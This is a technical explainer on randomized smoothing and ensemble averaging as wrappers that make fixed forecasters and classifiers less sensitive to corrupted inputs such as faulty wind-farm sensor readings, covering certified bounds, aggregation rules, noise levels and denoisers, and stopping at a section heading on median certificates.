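# Randomized smoothing and ensemble averaging around a fixed predictor: how they work, what they guarantee, and how they hold up when inputs are corrupted

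## Fixed predictors, corrupted inputs and what protection means

Randomized smoothing and ensemble aggregation are two ways of making a trained machine-learning model less sensitive to errors in its input without changing the model. Randomized smoothing adds random noise to many copies of the input, runs the model on each copy, and returns a summary of the outputs, such as their mean or median. Ensemble aggregation runs several separately trained models on the same input and combines their answers. Smoothing was developed mainly for image classification, where there is a proof that small changes to an image cannot change the label. Its use for models that output numbers, such as forecasts of demand, power or temperature, is more recent and less established.

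A wind farm operator might forecast a turbine's power over the next six hours from the last 96 hours of readings on 65 channels. *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues, 2026) includes a real task of this size. Suppose the operator bought the forecaster from a supplier and cannot retrain it, and a wind-speed sensor begins to read too low by a constant amount. The sensor feeds the forecaster but not the turbine's controls, so the fault may lower the forecast without changing the power the turbine will produce.

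### Where a defence can act

The forecaster here is a base predictor, a trained model whose parameters stay fixed. A wrapper is a procedure, added after training, that queries one or more base predictors and combines their outputs. It needs only black-box access, which means submitting inputs and reading outputs without seeing the model's weights or gradients. In the literature on attacks, surveyed in *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (Anderson, Gautam and Sojoudi, 2022), the same term describes what an attacker knows. An operator with black-box access may well face an attacker who has a full copy of the model.

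Retraining is the main alternative to a wrapper. In randomized training, the developer adds noise to the training inputs so that the model learns to handle it. In adversarial training, the developer attacks the model during training and teaches it to answer correctly on the attacked inputs. Both methods require the training data, computing resources and permission to alter the model, and the turbine operator has none of these.

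Input repair leaves the predictor unchanged and tries to correct the readings by filling gaps, filtering spikes or removing noise. Smoothing also changes the input, but only to generate a spread of outputs, not to recover the true reading. Windmann and colleagues therefore class it, along with ensemble aggregation, as an output-level method. Ensembles require several trained models, so an operator who has only one purchased forecaster can use smoothing but not ensemble averaging.

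How much a wrapper achieves depends heavily on how the fixed model behaves on noisy inputs. *Denoised Smoothing* (Salman, Sun and colleagues, 2020) is aimed at people in much the operator's position, such as customers of a commercial image-recognition service who cannot see inside it. It measures certified accuracy, the share of test images that a smoothed classifier labels correctly with a proof that no input change up to a stated size alters the label. Plain smoothing around an off-the-shelf network for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, certified 4% of images. Placing a trained denoiser between the added noise and the untouched network raised the figure to 31% at the same size of change, so most of the gain in this experiment came from repairing the input. The proof behind smoothing holds for any classifier, but it certifies few images when the classifier fails on noisy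 ones.

### Three threats that share the word "shift"

Much of the theory of smoothing concerns small worst-case perturbations. Here an adversary, real or imagined, may add any change δ to the input as long as its size stays below a limit. The usual measure of size is the Euclidean or ℓ2 norm,

‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δ_d²),

where d is the number of values in the input. All changes with a norm of at most r form a ball of radius r, and Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, call a classifier robust at an input if its label stays the same for every change in the ball. The norm adds up small changes. An error of 0.1 on each of 96 readings has a norm of about 0.98, the same as an error of 0.98 on a single reading. For images, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized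 Smoothing*, give a similar sense of scale: a norm of 1.0 could change one pixel by its full range of 255 brightness levels, or 1,000 pixels by 8 levels each.

Inputs can be corrupted by accident when sensors wear out, networks drop messages, clocks lose synchronization, or preprocessing scripts contain mistakes. Windmann and colleagues stress that many such faults have structure. A channel may stay biased for days, freeze at its last valid value, or slip out of time with its neighbours, and still look plausible. These faults are milder than an attack in one respect, because no adversary chose them to do the most harm to the particular model. But they have no size limit and can be far larger than any perturbation in a small norm ball. As in an attack, the true target does not change, so the forecast should not change either.

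A process shift is a change in the world. The wind actually falls, or the owner reconfigures the turbine so that it produces less power from the same wind. The correct forecast changes too, so a forecast that stays the same is wrong.

The standard terms in forecasting research do not make this distinction. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Time Series* (2025) defines covariate shift as a change in the distribution of inputs, P(X), while the relation of target to input, P(Y | X), stays the same. In concept shift, P(Y | X) changes and P(X) stays the same. *Model-Agnostic Online Certificate-Driven Calibration for Time Series Forecasting Under Distribution Shift* (2026) lists sensor replacement and recalibration as typical covariate shifts, but they fit that definition only if a recorded value still means what it did before. If a sensor starts to read 2 units too low, a recorded 8 stands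 for a true 10, so the relation between the recorded input and the target has changed even though the process has not.

*Conformal Prediction with Stable Measurement Mechanisms* (2026) gives an example in which it is impossible to tell from sensor readings alone, however many there are, which of two assumptions holds. The readings come to follow a normal distribution with mean 2 and variance 2. If the sensor works as before and the outcomes have changed, the average outcome is 2 and the best prediction from a reading z is z/2 + 1. If the relation from reading to outcome is the same as before, the average outcome is 1 and the best prediction is z/2.

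*Distinguishing Process Change, Instrument Fault and Data-Path Corruption in Streaming Telemetry* (2026) similarly proves that, in a stream of readings from one instrument, a sudden step in the process and an equal step in the sensor's bias produce readings with the same distribution. Outside knowledge can sometimes distinguish them. If a process cannot change by more than ρ between samples, then a step larger than mρ that completes within m samples must come from the instrument. For example, if a tank can warm by at most half a degree a minute, a five-degree rise in its readings over two minutes must come from the instrument. A slow drift in the sensor is harder to identify because a real trend could produce the same readings, but a second channel that measures the process's rate of change will eventually distinguish the two.

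Smoothing and averaging both make the output less responsive to certain input changes, regardless of what caused them. Neither method provides a way to tell whether a change should be ignored, so that decision has to be made separately.

### From labels to numbers

Lecuyer and colleagues derived their defence from differential privacy, a technique that adds noise to computations on a database so that no single record can change the distribution of results by much. They treated an image as the database and its pixels as the records. With calibrated noise added inside the network, a small change to the image can change each label's average score only slightly, so a label with a large enough lead still has the highest score. This was the first provable defence to work on networks as large as those used for ImageNet.

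Cohen and colleagues tightened the guarantee and turned the procedure into a vote: the smoothed classifier returns the label that the base classifier gives most often on noisy copies of the input. If that label has probability at least p > ½ under Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, no input change with an ℓ2 norm below σΦ⁻¹(p) can alter the result, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the radius is about 0.64. On ImageNet they reached a certified accuracy of 49% for changes of norm up to 0.5, but they had trained their base classifier on noisy images. Salman and colleagues found 4% at the same radius for a classifier that had not been trained on noisy images, which is the better guide to what smoothing alone does for a fixed predictor.

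Almost any change to the input shifts a predicted number a little, so a useful guarantee for a forecaster has to bound how far the prediction can move. A classifier's guarantee can instead be that the label stays the same.

Extreme outputs can also make the mean unstable. Suppose a base predictor returns 0 on nearly all noisy copies of an input, but 1,000,000 on one copy in 10,000. The mean is 100. An input change that doubles the share of extreme outputs, to two in 10,000, moves the mean to 200 but would not change the result of a vote. Classifier scores lie between 0 and 1, which limits how far their mean can move. The bound of Lecuyer and colleagues contains the largest possible output as a multiplier, and a power or price forecast may have no maximum. *Detection as Regression* (Chiang, Kumar and colleagues, 2020), which certifies the coordinates of boxes that an object detector draws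 in a photograph, reports that guarantees for the mean grow looser as the range of possible outputs widens, and are empty when the range is infinite. Certificates for regression avoid this problem by using medians, trimmed means or extra measurements such as the variance of the noisy outputs.

A point forecast gives one number for each future step, such as 1,400 kW at three o'clock. A probabilistic forecast gives a distribution for each step, either as a set of quantiles or as the parameters of a known family such as the Gaussian. A retailer deciding how much stock to hold needs the distribution, because running out and overstocking have different costs. For probabilistic forecasts, stability means that the whole distribution stays close to the original when the input changes, since a change could double the spread without changing the mean. Yoon, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Probabilistic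 Time Series Forecasting*, extended smoothing to probabilistic forecasters, and *Robust Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting* (2022) applied it to models that predict many series at once.

### Three error measures, and a stable forecast that is wrong

The operator can test whether a wrapper helps by replaying old data with simulated faults and comparing the forecasts with the turbine's actual output. Clean error is the mean squared error on uncorrupted inputs, and fault-time error is the mean squared error on corrupted inputs, measured against the same targets. The degradation ratio is fault-time error divided by clean error, so a ratio of 1 means the fault added no error and a ratio of 2 means it doubled the error.

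Fault-time error and the degradation ratio can move in opposite directions. Suppose a wrapper lowers a forecaster's clean error from 1.0 to 0.8 and its fault-time error from 2.0 to 1.8. The forecasts improve in both conditions, but the degradation ratio rises from 2.0 to 2.25, because subtracting the same amount from both errors always raises the ratio when fault-time error is the larger. Adding the same amount to both lowers it, so a wrapper that increased the errors to 1.5 and 2.5 would reduce the ratio to 1.67 and appear to improve robustness, even though its forecasts would be worse in both conditions.

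The effect appears on a small scale in real measurements. On air-quality data from Beijing, Windmann and colleagues found that ensembles cut both clean error and worst-case fault-time error by an average of 0.009, while the ratio rose by 0.007. Differences between models can be much larger. On data from an electricity transformer, a recurrent network had a worst-case ratio of 1.06 and a simple linear model had 1.25. The linear model still had the lower error under faults, 0.548 against 0.707, because its clean error was much lower.

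Behind the disagreement lies the difference between stability and accuracy. A prediction is stable if it moves little when the input changes, and accurate if it is close to the truth. Write g for the wrapped predictor, x for the clean input, δ for the corruption and y for the true target. Then

|g(x + δ) − y| ≤ |g(x) − y| + |g(x + δ) − g(x)|.

The left side is the error the operator suffers during the fault. The right side contains the error on clean data and the movement of the output. A certificate limits only the movement. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (Zhang and Frank, 2026) states its certificate in this form, as a limit on how far the smoothed prediction can move from its value at the clean input. An operator can compute such a bound before the outcome is known because it does not depend on the true target, but for the same reason it does not measure accuracy. If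 the forecast is 1,000 kW, the certified movement is 50 kW and the turbine goes on to produce 1,600 kW, the certificate is still correct even though the forecast was wrong by 600 kW. In the extreme case, a model that outputs the same number for every input has a perfect certificate at every radius and a degradation ratio of 1.

Yoon and colleagues qualify their definition of robustness by saying that a stable model's forecasts stay good under attack if the model also predicts well on clean data. Smoothing can make predictions on clean data worse, because averaging may itself produce a bad answer. *Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction Functions* (Figueiredo, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a car approaching a junction while its software predicts the path of an oncoming vehicle, which will either turn across the junction first or wait until the car has passed.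 A good predictor gives weight to both paths, but its smoothed version returns their average, a path that neither kind of driver would take. When the researchers grouped the noisy outputs into clusters and smoothed each cluster separately, a quadrotor drone steering around obstacles had 90% fewer collisions than with the best earlier smoothing method.

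## Building a smoothed predictor: noise, queries and the averaging rule

A smoothed predictor is a short program that queries a base predictor f. Let x be an input of d numbers, σ the noise level and N the number of queries. The program has four steps.

1. Scale the inputs. Divide each channel by its standard deviation in past clean data, so that a noise level of 0.1 means a tenth of the normal variation on every channel.
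2. Draw N noise vectors, ε₁ to ε_N. Each holds d independent values from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.
3. Add each noise vector to the scaled input, convert the result back to the original units, and query f on it.
4. Combine the N outputs into one prediction by a fixed rule, such as the mean.

With the mean as the rule, the program computes

g_N(x) = (1/N) · [f(x + ε₁) + … + f(x + ε_N)].

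This approximates the ideal smoothed predictor g(x) = E[f(x + ε)], the average over all possible noise. In *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction*, Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026) applied this average with N = 20 to two published models that predict vehicle paths.

Without scaling, noise large enough to overwhelm a channel with values below 1 would be negligible in a channel with values in the thousands. The scale factors should be constants, because recomputing them from each input window would let a fault change the noise as well as the reading. For example, a spike of 7.5 standard deviations, the largest in the benchmark of Windmann and colleagues, would raise the standard deviation of a 96-reading window by about a quarter.

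Even a small σ can add a lot of noise to an input with many values. The turbine operator's input has 96 × 65 = 6,240 values, so the noise vector has an ℓ2 norm of about σ√6,240, or 79σ. Certified radii are usually a few multiples of σ at most. The program therefore queries f at points much farther from x than any change the guarantee will cover, and f has to give sensible outputs there.

Step 4 also requires each part of one output to correspond to a part of the others. A forecaster that returns six numbers for the next six hours meets this requirement, but an object detector returns a list of boxes whose length and order vary from one noisy copy to the next. Chiang and colleagues had to sort the boxes and group them by label and position before they could combine them. With the same detector and noise, better sorting and grouping raised average precision, a standard score for detectors,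 from 17.6% to 32.0%.

### Mean, median, percentile and trimmed mean

The rules for combining outputs differ most in how they treat extreme values. Suppose ten queries return forecasts of 98, 99, 99, 100, 100, 100, 101, 101, 102 and 5,000 kW, and then the 102 also jumps to 5,000.

| Rule | One output of 5,000 | Two outputs of 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 590 | 1,080 |
| Median | 100 | 100 |
| 90th percentile (ninth smallest) | 102 | 5,000 |
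| Trimmed mean (drops one at each end) | 100.25 | 712.5 |

The median stays among the ordinary values as long as fewer than half the outputs are extreme. A trimmed mean resists extreme outputs until one side has more of them than it discards there, and then it behaves like a mean. High and low percentiles make poor predictions because a small share of extreme outputs can shift them, but they are useful for measuring the spread of the noisy outputs. Chiang and colleagues use them to build their guarantee for the median.

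*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized α-Smoothing for Regression Models* (Rekavandi, Farokhi and colleagues, 2024) uses tools from robust statistics to adapt smoothing to regression models with unbounded outputs. Its α-smoothing trims a few extreme outputs and averages the rest, which loses less information than taking the median. Windmann and colleagues use the same rule in their benchmark.

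Limiting each output before averaging makes the mean safer. In *Certified Human Trajectory Prediction*, Bahari, Saadatnejad and colleagues (2024) smoothed three models that predict where pedestrians will walk. They clamped each model's later outputs to the range of values it had predicted on its training data. A turbine operator could use zero and the turbine's rated power as the limits. Even with clamping, the mean gave much wider guaranteed ranges than the median in their tests.

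When the base predictor outputs a single number, the median of its outputs is always a value it could have produced, if the program takes one of the two middle outputs when the number of queries is even. This helps when the average of two plausible answers is implausible. But if the program takes the median separately at each time step, as Bahari and colleagues do, the forecast as a whole may be one the predictor could not have produced. If three queries return the two-hour forecasts (0, 10), (5, 0) and (10, 5), the separate medians give (5, 5), which no query returned.

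### How many queries

If the outputs have standard deviation s under the noise, the mean of N outputs has a random error with standard deviation s/√N. To halve the error, the operator needs four times as many queries. With s = 50 kW, the error would be 11 kW for the 20 queries that Schumann and colleagues used, 5 kW for the 100 that Bahari and colleagues used, and 1.1 kW for the 2,000 that Chiang and colleagues used. For normally distributed outputs, the median's error is about 25% larger than the mean's.

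The formula is misleading when extreme outputs are rare. The earlier predictor returns 1,000,000 on one noisy copy in 10,000 and 0 on the rest, so its ideal mean is 100. With 100 queries, the program returns 0 about 99% of the time and 10,000 or more the rest of the time. An operator who measured s from those 100 outputs would usually get 0 and conclude that the estimate was exact.

The computation required grows in proportion to N. Chiang and colleagues report that smoothing multiplied the computation for their evaluation by 2,000. Running the queries in parallel saves time. Bahari and colleagues processed 100 noisy copies of a 4.8-second sequence in under 0.1 seconds on one graphics card. That is easily fast enough for an hourly power forecast, but an operator who pays a supplier for each query would pay 100 times as much.

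Proving a guarantee takes more queries than making a prediction. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) says the method's main weakness is the time that both take. It describes a trade-off between the chance of certifying an input that is not robust, the chance of failing to certify one that is, and the number of queries. It suggests fixing the two error rates and letting them determine the number of queries. An input whose noisy outputs agree closely then needs far fewer queries than a borderline one.

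Because the noise is random, two runs on the same input give slightly different predictions. An operator who needs repeatable predictions can store one set of noise vectors and reuse it. But the usual guarantees assume that the noise is independent of the input, so they no longer hold against an attacker who has obtained the stored vectors.

### What averaging does to a function

Suppose for the moment that the input is a single number and f is smooth. Near x,

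f(x + ε) ≈ f(x) + f′(x)ε + ½f″(x)ε².

The noise has mean 0 and its square has mean σ², so the middle term disappears on averaging and

g(x) ≈ f(x) + (σ²/2)f″(x).

With many inputs, the second derivative becomes the Laplacian Δf, the sum of the second derivatives in each coordinate, and g ≈ f + (σ²/2)Δf. Averaging therefore lowers peaks, where f curves downward, and raises valleys. The correction does not depend on the slope of f.

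A wave shows what happens when the noise is not small. If f(x) = sin(kx), then exactly

g(x) = e^(−k²σ²/2) sin(kx).

Smoothing removes most of the fast variation in the base predictor and leaves slow variation nearly intact. For example, a wave with a wavelength of 10σ keeps 82% of its amplitude, while one with a wavelength of about 3σ (k = 2/σ) keeps 14%.

A step is the case where smoothing helps most. Let f be 0 for negative x and 10 otherwise. The smoothed value is 10 times the probability that x + ε is at least 0, so

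g(x) = 10Φ(x/σ),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5, moving the input from −0.01 to 0.01 changes f by 10 and g by only 0.16. The price is an error on either side of the step. At x = 0.5 the base predictor returns 10 and the smoothed one returns 8.4.

Median smoothing, by contrast, leaves this step unchanged. At any positive x, more than half the noisy copies are positive, so the median is 10. At any negative x it is 0. The same is true of any continuous function of one input that only rises or only falls, because the middle noisy input then produces the middle output. Chiang and colleagues present this closeness to the original function as an advantage of the median, since it blurs less, but in such cases the median also removes none of the sensitivity.

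### Linear predictors gain nothing

For a linear predictor, f(x) = w·x + b, where w is a list of weights and b a constant. Then

g(x) = E[w·(x + ε) + b] = w·x + b + w·E[ε] = f(x),

because the noise has mean 0. Mean smoothing returns the predictor unchanged. Whatever change δ a fault makes to the input, the base forecast and the smoothed forecast both move by w·δ, so smoothing cannot reduce the sensitivity of a linear predictor to any fault at any noise level. The noisy outputs are spread symmetrically around f(x), so the median and a trimmed mean that discards equal shares at both ends give the same result. Another percentile adds a constant, which also leaves the sensitivity as it was.

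A general bound by Zhang and Frank confirms this. They prove that the variance of the noisy outputs is at least σ²‖∇g‖², where ∇g is the gradient of the smoothed predictor, and use any variance above that minimum to limit how much the function could bend. A linear predictor has exactly the minimum variance, so their bound on the output change for an input change of norm R is R‖∇g‖ = R‖w‖, which is also the most the base predictor's output can change.

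In practice, smoothing would make the operator's forecasts slightly worse. With N queries, the smoothed forecast has a random error of variance σ²‖w‖²/N, which adds the same amount to the expected clean error and the expected fault-time error. If faults increase the error, this lowers the degradation ratio even though the forecasts are worse.

Linear forecasters are used in practice, and Windmann and colleagues include one, DLinear, among the base models they test. The result also matters for the many neural networks built from linear pieces, because averaging changes their output only where the noise moves some copies of the input across a boundary between pieces. With f(x) = 2x + sin(10x) and σ = 0.3, smoothing cuts the sine wave to about 1% of its height and leaves the trend 2x unchanged. If a sensor reads 0.5 too low, the smoothed forecast still falls by about 1. Smoothing can remove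 a network's erratic responses to small changes, but if the network has correctly learned that less wind means less power, a wind sensor that reads low will still lower the forecast.

### Choosing the noise level

Raising σ makes the output more stable but less faithful to the base predictor. For a predictor whose outputs lie between l and u, the steepest possible slope after mean smoothing is (u − l)/(σ√(2π)). A smoothed step from l to u has this slope at its centre. Doubling σ halves this maximum slope but, while σ is small, roughly quadruples the bias from averaging, which is about (σ²/2)Δf.

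Setting σ = 0 returns the base predictor, and a very large σ returns nearly the same number for every input. Bahari and colleagues tried values between 0.08 and 0.4 metres. At 0.08, the error in a pedestrian's final position rose by 1% to 6%, depending on the model. The right value depends on the model. One of their models needed σ = 0.32 to guarantee a range of about 0.72 metres around the predicted final position, and another needed only 0.16.

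The choice of which inputs to add noise to can matter as much as the amount of noise. Schumann and colleagues compared noise on a vehicle's recorded positions with noise on its controls, such as acceleration, from which they recalculated the path. Independent noise on positions makes a car appear to jump from side to side, while noise on the controls gives a path that a car could drive. They chose the control noise so that its accumulated effect roughly matched the position noise, though they caution that the two scales may not be fully comparable. The table gives the average distance in metres between the predicted and actual paths on clean data, for models that had not been trained with the noise.

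| Model and data | No smoothing | Positions, σ = 0.25 | Positions, σ = 1 | Controls, σ = 0.25 | Controls, σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++, driving simulator | 0.473 | 0.471 | 0.676 | 0.637 | 1.237 |
| ADAPT, driving simulator | 1.169 | 1.420 | 6.576 | 1.164 | 1.394 |
| Trajectron++, roundabouts | 0.116 | 0.341 | 0.614 | 0.533 | 0.793 |
| ADAPT, roundabouts | 0.537 | 1.504 | 3.541 | 0.494 | 0.789 |

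At the smallest noise level, the effect of smoothing ranged from cutting the error by 8% to more than quadrupling it. ADAPT did much better with noise on the controls, while Trajectron++ did better with noise on the positions. Schumann and colleagues conclude that smoothing reduces accuracy on clean data marginally at most. They acknowledge Trajectron++ on roundabouts as an exception, but it is a large one, since even the best setting tripled the error. An operator could not have predicted these results from the design of the two models, so the only safe course is to measure error on clean data for the actual predictor at several noise levels.

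The guarantee covers only the inputs that receive noise. When Bahari and colleagues added noise to one pedestrian's path, the guarantee covered errors in that path only, with a range of 0.99 metres. Adding noise to every path in the scene extended the guarantee to all of them but widened the range to 1.21 metres. The prediction error was 1.13 metres in both cases. A turbine operator worried only about the wind-speed sensor could likewise add noise to that channel alone.

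A fixed σ suits readings that stay on one scale. A retailer that sells ten units of one product a day and 10,000 of another would do better with relative noise, which is proportional to the reading. One way to add it is to replace each reading x with x(1 + ε). Another is to multiply x by e^ε, which is the same as adding ordinary noise to its logarithm. The logarithmic version keeps the standard guarantee, now for proportional changes, because the noise level is constant on the logarithmic scale. It cannot handle readings of zero, and it inflates the inputs by about 0.5% on average when σ = 0.1.

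With x(1 + ε), the noise level depends on the input, but the standard proof assumes it is constant. Cohen and colleagues use a single σ for all inputs. The step from 0 to 10 again shows why this matters. At x = 0.2, the smoothed value is 9.8 with σ = 0.1 and 5.8 with σ = 1. If a rule for choosing σ switched between these values near this point, a tiny change in the input would move the prediction by 4, even though each smoothed function is stable on its own.

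Small noise gives good accuracy at small radii and large noise allows large radii, however, so a single σ must sacrifice one or the other. In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) calculated which σ gave the largest certified radius for each test image in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The best value varied widely between images, although the classifier stayed the same.

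They prove that the guarantee survives if σ is constant in a ball around the input. The certified radius is then the smaller of the radius within which σ stays constant and the usual radius for the label. To establish that σ stays constant, they choose it with a second smoothed classifier, which has its own fixed noise level and uses the permitted values of σ as its labels. Running both classifiers adds about 60% to the computation needed for a prediction. Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 15.6% higher at a radius of 0.5 and 20.0% higher at 0.75, in relative terms, than with earlier methods that vary the noise by input.

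To train the second classifier, Sun and colleagues certify each training image at every permitted σ and use the σ that gives the largest radius as the training label. Making these labels requires only queries to the main classifier. Their full method also retrains the main classifier, but they describe a version that selects among existing smoothed classifiers without changing them. All their evidence comes from image classification. A forecaster would need a different target for the second model, such as the σ that gives the narrowest guaranteed range for an acceptable clean error.

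### When the predictor has never met noise

The most serious practical problem is that an ordinary predictor has learned only from clean inputs. If its outputs on noisy copies are wrong, averaging them gives a wrong answer too, which is why Salman and colleagues could certify so few ImageNet images with an unmodified classifier. On CIFAR-10, the smoothed classifier labelled only about 10% of images correctly even without an attack, no better than guessing among the ten classes.

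A predictor's accuracy on clean inputs is a poor guide to its accuracy after smoothing. Chiang and colleagues smoothed three object detectors. Before smoothing, Mask R-CNN and Faster R-CNN had higher average precision (51.3% and 50.5%) than YOLOv3 (48.7%). After smoothing, both had lower precision than YOLOv3 and less than half its certified precision. An operator who can choose between suppliers should therefore compare their predictors on noisy inputs.

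Denoised smoothing, the remedy that Salman and colleagues introduced in 2020, queries f(D(x + ε)), where D is a denoiser. The guarantee needs no new proof because D and f together count as a base predictor. The denoiser only has to remove Gaussian noise of a known level, which is much easier than finding or removing an attacker's change. Salman and colleagues trained a separate denoiser for each σ.

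Salman and colleagues compared two goals for training the denoiser: minimizing the mean squared error between the denoised and clean images, and making the fixed classifier give both images the same label, which they call stability. Stability worked better on CIFAR-10, but training for it requires gradients through the classifier, so a customer with black-box access cannot do it directly. They therefore trained the denoiser against substitute classifiers, and part of the benefit carried over to the real one. At a radius of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, certified accuracy was 3% without a denoiser, 20% with one trained on substitutes, and 41% with one trained on the classifier itself. Retraining the classifier on noisy images gave 45%. On ImageNet, training on substitutes did almost as well as training on the classifier itself, with 31% against 33%.

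### The shift a denoiser introduces

Later work replaced these custom denoisers with diffusion models, which generate images by starting from noise and removing it in small steps. A diffusion model therefore already contains a denoiser for many noise levels. In 2022 Carlini and colleagues showed that combining an existing diffusion model with an existing classifier could give strong certificates without further training. Their method, diffusion denoised smoothing, estimates the noise once and subtracts it, because running all the steps would be slow and accumulate errors.

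Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, showed that this estimate has a cost. Write the added noise as σε, where ε has standard deviation 1, and let ε̂ be the diffusion model's estimate of ε. The denoised image is then

x + σε − σε̂ = x + σ(ε − ε̂).

The classifier receives the clean image plus σ times the error in the estimate. On 3,000 CIFAR-10 images, the distance between the clean and denoised images grew steadily with σ. Hedayatnia and colleagues call this a covariate shift, because the classifier's inputs no longer resemble the images it was trained on.

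They measured its effect by comparing three classifiers behind the same denoiser. They left the first unchanged and trained the second further on denoised images. For the third, they searched for noise that the diffusion model estimated incorrectly in ways that caused classification errors, and trained the classifier on those cases. The table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, with the best σ for each radius.

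| Classifier behind the denoiser | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 0.75 | Radius 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 61.4% | 45.2% | 30.6% | 23.0% |
| Further training on denoised images | 69.6% | 57.0% | 48.8% | 42.8% |
| Further training on the worst cases | 69.6% | 62.8% | 54.6% | 46.6% |

Leaving the classifier unchanged thus lowered certified accuracy by 17.6 percentage points at a radius of 0.5 and by half at 1.0. On ImageNet at 0.5, the three figures were 62%, 68% and 74%, though these come from only 100 images. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the differences were no more than a few points.

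The results at each noise level support this explanation. With σ = 0.25 and no attack, the unchanged classifier labelled 78.4% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, and the one trained further on denoised images labelled 79.0% correctly. With σ = 1, the figures were 38.6% and 61.6%. The gap was large only at σ = 1, where the denoiser's errors were large. If extra training had simply produced a better classifier, a large gap should have appeared at both levels.

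### Remedies that leave the predictor fixed

Both kinds of further training change the classifier's parameters, so the turbine operator cannot use them. The operator can instead improve the denoiser or choose a smaller σ, which reduces the mismatch but also shrinks the certified radii. Hedayatnia and colleagues consider retraining the diffusion model with the stability goal. This would leave the classifier unchanged, but they judge it resource-intensive and not always practical. Training an ordinary denoiser by mean squared error needs only clean inputs, without labels or access to the predictor. An operator with a few years of uncorrupted sensor records has the necessary data.

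A filter applied after the noise is added becomes part of the base predictor and leaves the guarantee unchanged. If the filter is applied before the noise, it acts on the corrupted input and may enlarge the corruption. *Filtered Randomized Smoothing* (2024), a paper on classifying radio signals, proves that the certified radius must then be divided by the filter's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which the filter can magnify a change.

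Discarding implausible noisy inputs is riskier than repairing them. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) shows that the usual radius can be invalid when a supplier's service rejects such inputs and the wrapper combines only the answers it gets back. If the service rejects nine copies in ten and 90% of the rest get the same label, only 9% of all the copies received that label. The share of rejected copies can also change as the input changes. In one of the paper's examples with σ = 1, the standard formula gives a radius of 0.19, but the label changes at a distance of 0.1.

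Their results also show that any fixed repair after the noise, such as clipping each reading to its physical range, keeps the guarantee. Discarding copies with readings outside fixed limits keeps it too, because the permitted inputs then form a convex set, one that contains the straight line between any two of its points. For other filters, the wrapper can include rejected queries in the total when it calculates the radius. Medians depend on the same kind of probability, so a cautious approach would be to count a rejected query as an extreme output, much as Chiang and colleagues fill in missing boxes with infinite values.

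Simple filters can serve as denoisers for time series. Bahari and colleagues tested three on pedestrian paths of nine recorded positions. When they added noise of 0.40 metres, a fitted polynomial left 0.36, a moving average left 0.29 and a Wiener filter, a classical method for separating a signal from noise, left 0.26. With the prediction error held at 1.2 metres, the Wiener filter narrowed the guaranteed range from 1.20 to 0.78 metres, and the predictor needed no retraining.

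A filter's benefit can also be mistaken for a benefit of randomized smoothing. A moving average is linear, so combining it with a linear forecaster gives a linear predictor, and adding noise and averaging the outputs changes nothing. Any gain in robustness comes from the filter, and the operator could get it with one query instead of 100. A moving average also doesn't correct the fault on the operator's wind-speed sensor, because when every reading in the window is 2 metres per second too low, the average is too low by the same amount.

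## Guarantees for a single predicted number

A certificate for regression is calculated from outputs that a smoothing program already collects from the base predictor f around an input x. The calculation gives a range that contains the smoothed prediction g for every input within a Euclidean distance R of x. The range widens with R/σ, so raising the noise level σ allows a larger radius as long as the outputs do not become much more spread out.

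During a fault, the operator has only the corrupted input. If it lies within R of the clean input, then the clean input also lies within R of it, so a range computed from the corrupted input contains the forecast that the smoothed predictor would have made without the fault.

### The mean needs limits on the output

The simplest certificate applies when every output of f lies between known limits l and u, such as zero and a turbine's rated power. Suppose the operator knows only these limits and the mean output g(x). Of all the functions consistent with this information, a step function's mean can change most when the input moves. The step function returns l on one side of a plane and u on the other, and its mean changes most when the input moves perpendicular to that plane.

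Let a = (g(x) − l)/(u − l) be the position of the prediction within its limits. The step returns u on a share a of the noisy copies. Moving the input a distance R towards the upper side raises this share to Φ(Φ⁻¹(a) + R/σ), and moving it the other way lowers the share to Φ(Φ⁻¹(a) − R/σ). Since no other function does worse, every change δ with an ℓ2 norm of at most R satisfies

l + (u − l)Φ(Φ⁻¹(a) − R/σ) ≤ g(x + δ) ≤ l + (u − l)Φ(Φ⁻¹(a) + R/σ).

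Chiang and colleagues obtain this bound by rescaling an earlier result about classifier scores between 0 and 1. No narrower range follows from the mean and the limits alone, because the step reaches both ends of this one.

Suppose the outputs lie between 0 and 100, the smoothed prediction is 50 and R is half of σ. The range is then 100Φ(−0.5) to 100Φ(0.5), or about 31 to 69. If the outputs could reach 1,000 instead, the same prediction would have a range of 16 to 126. The range is narrower near a limit, so with limits of 0 and 100, a prediction of 5 has a range of 1.6 to 12.6. Chiang and colleagues point out that object detectors therefore have the weakest guarantees for boxes in the middle of a picture, which gives an attacker a reason to target that area.

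The operator has to estimate only g(x), but the estimate needs a margin of error. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average of bounded values, gives one without further assumptions. With 2,000 queries and outputs limited to between 0 and 100, the true mean g(x) lies within 4.4 of the average with 99.9% confidence, which widens the range from 31 to 69 to about 27 to 73. This range applies to the ideal mean over all possible noise, but the operator's forecast is an average of N outputs, which adds its own random error.

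### The median needs none

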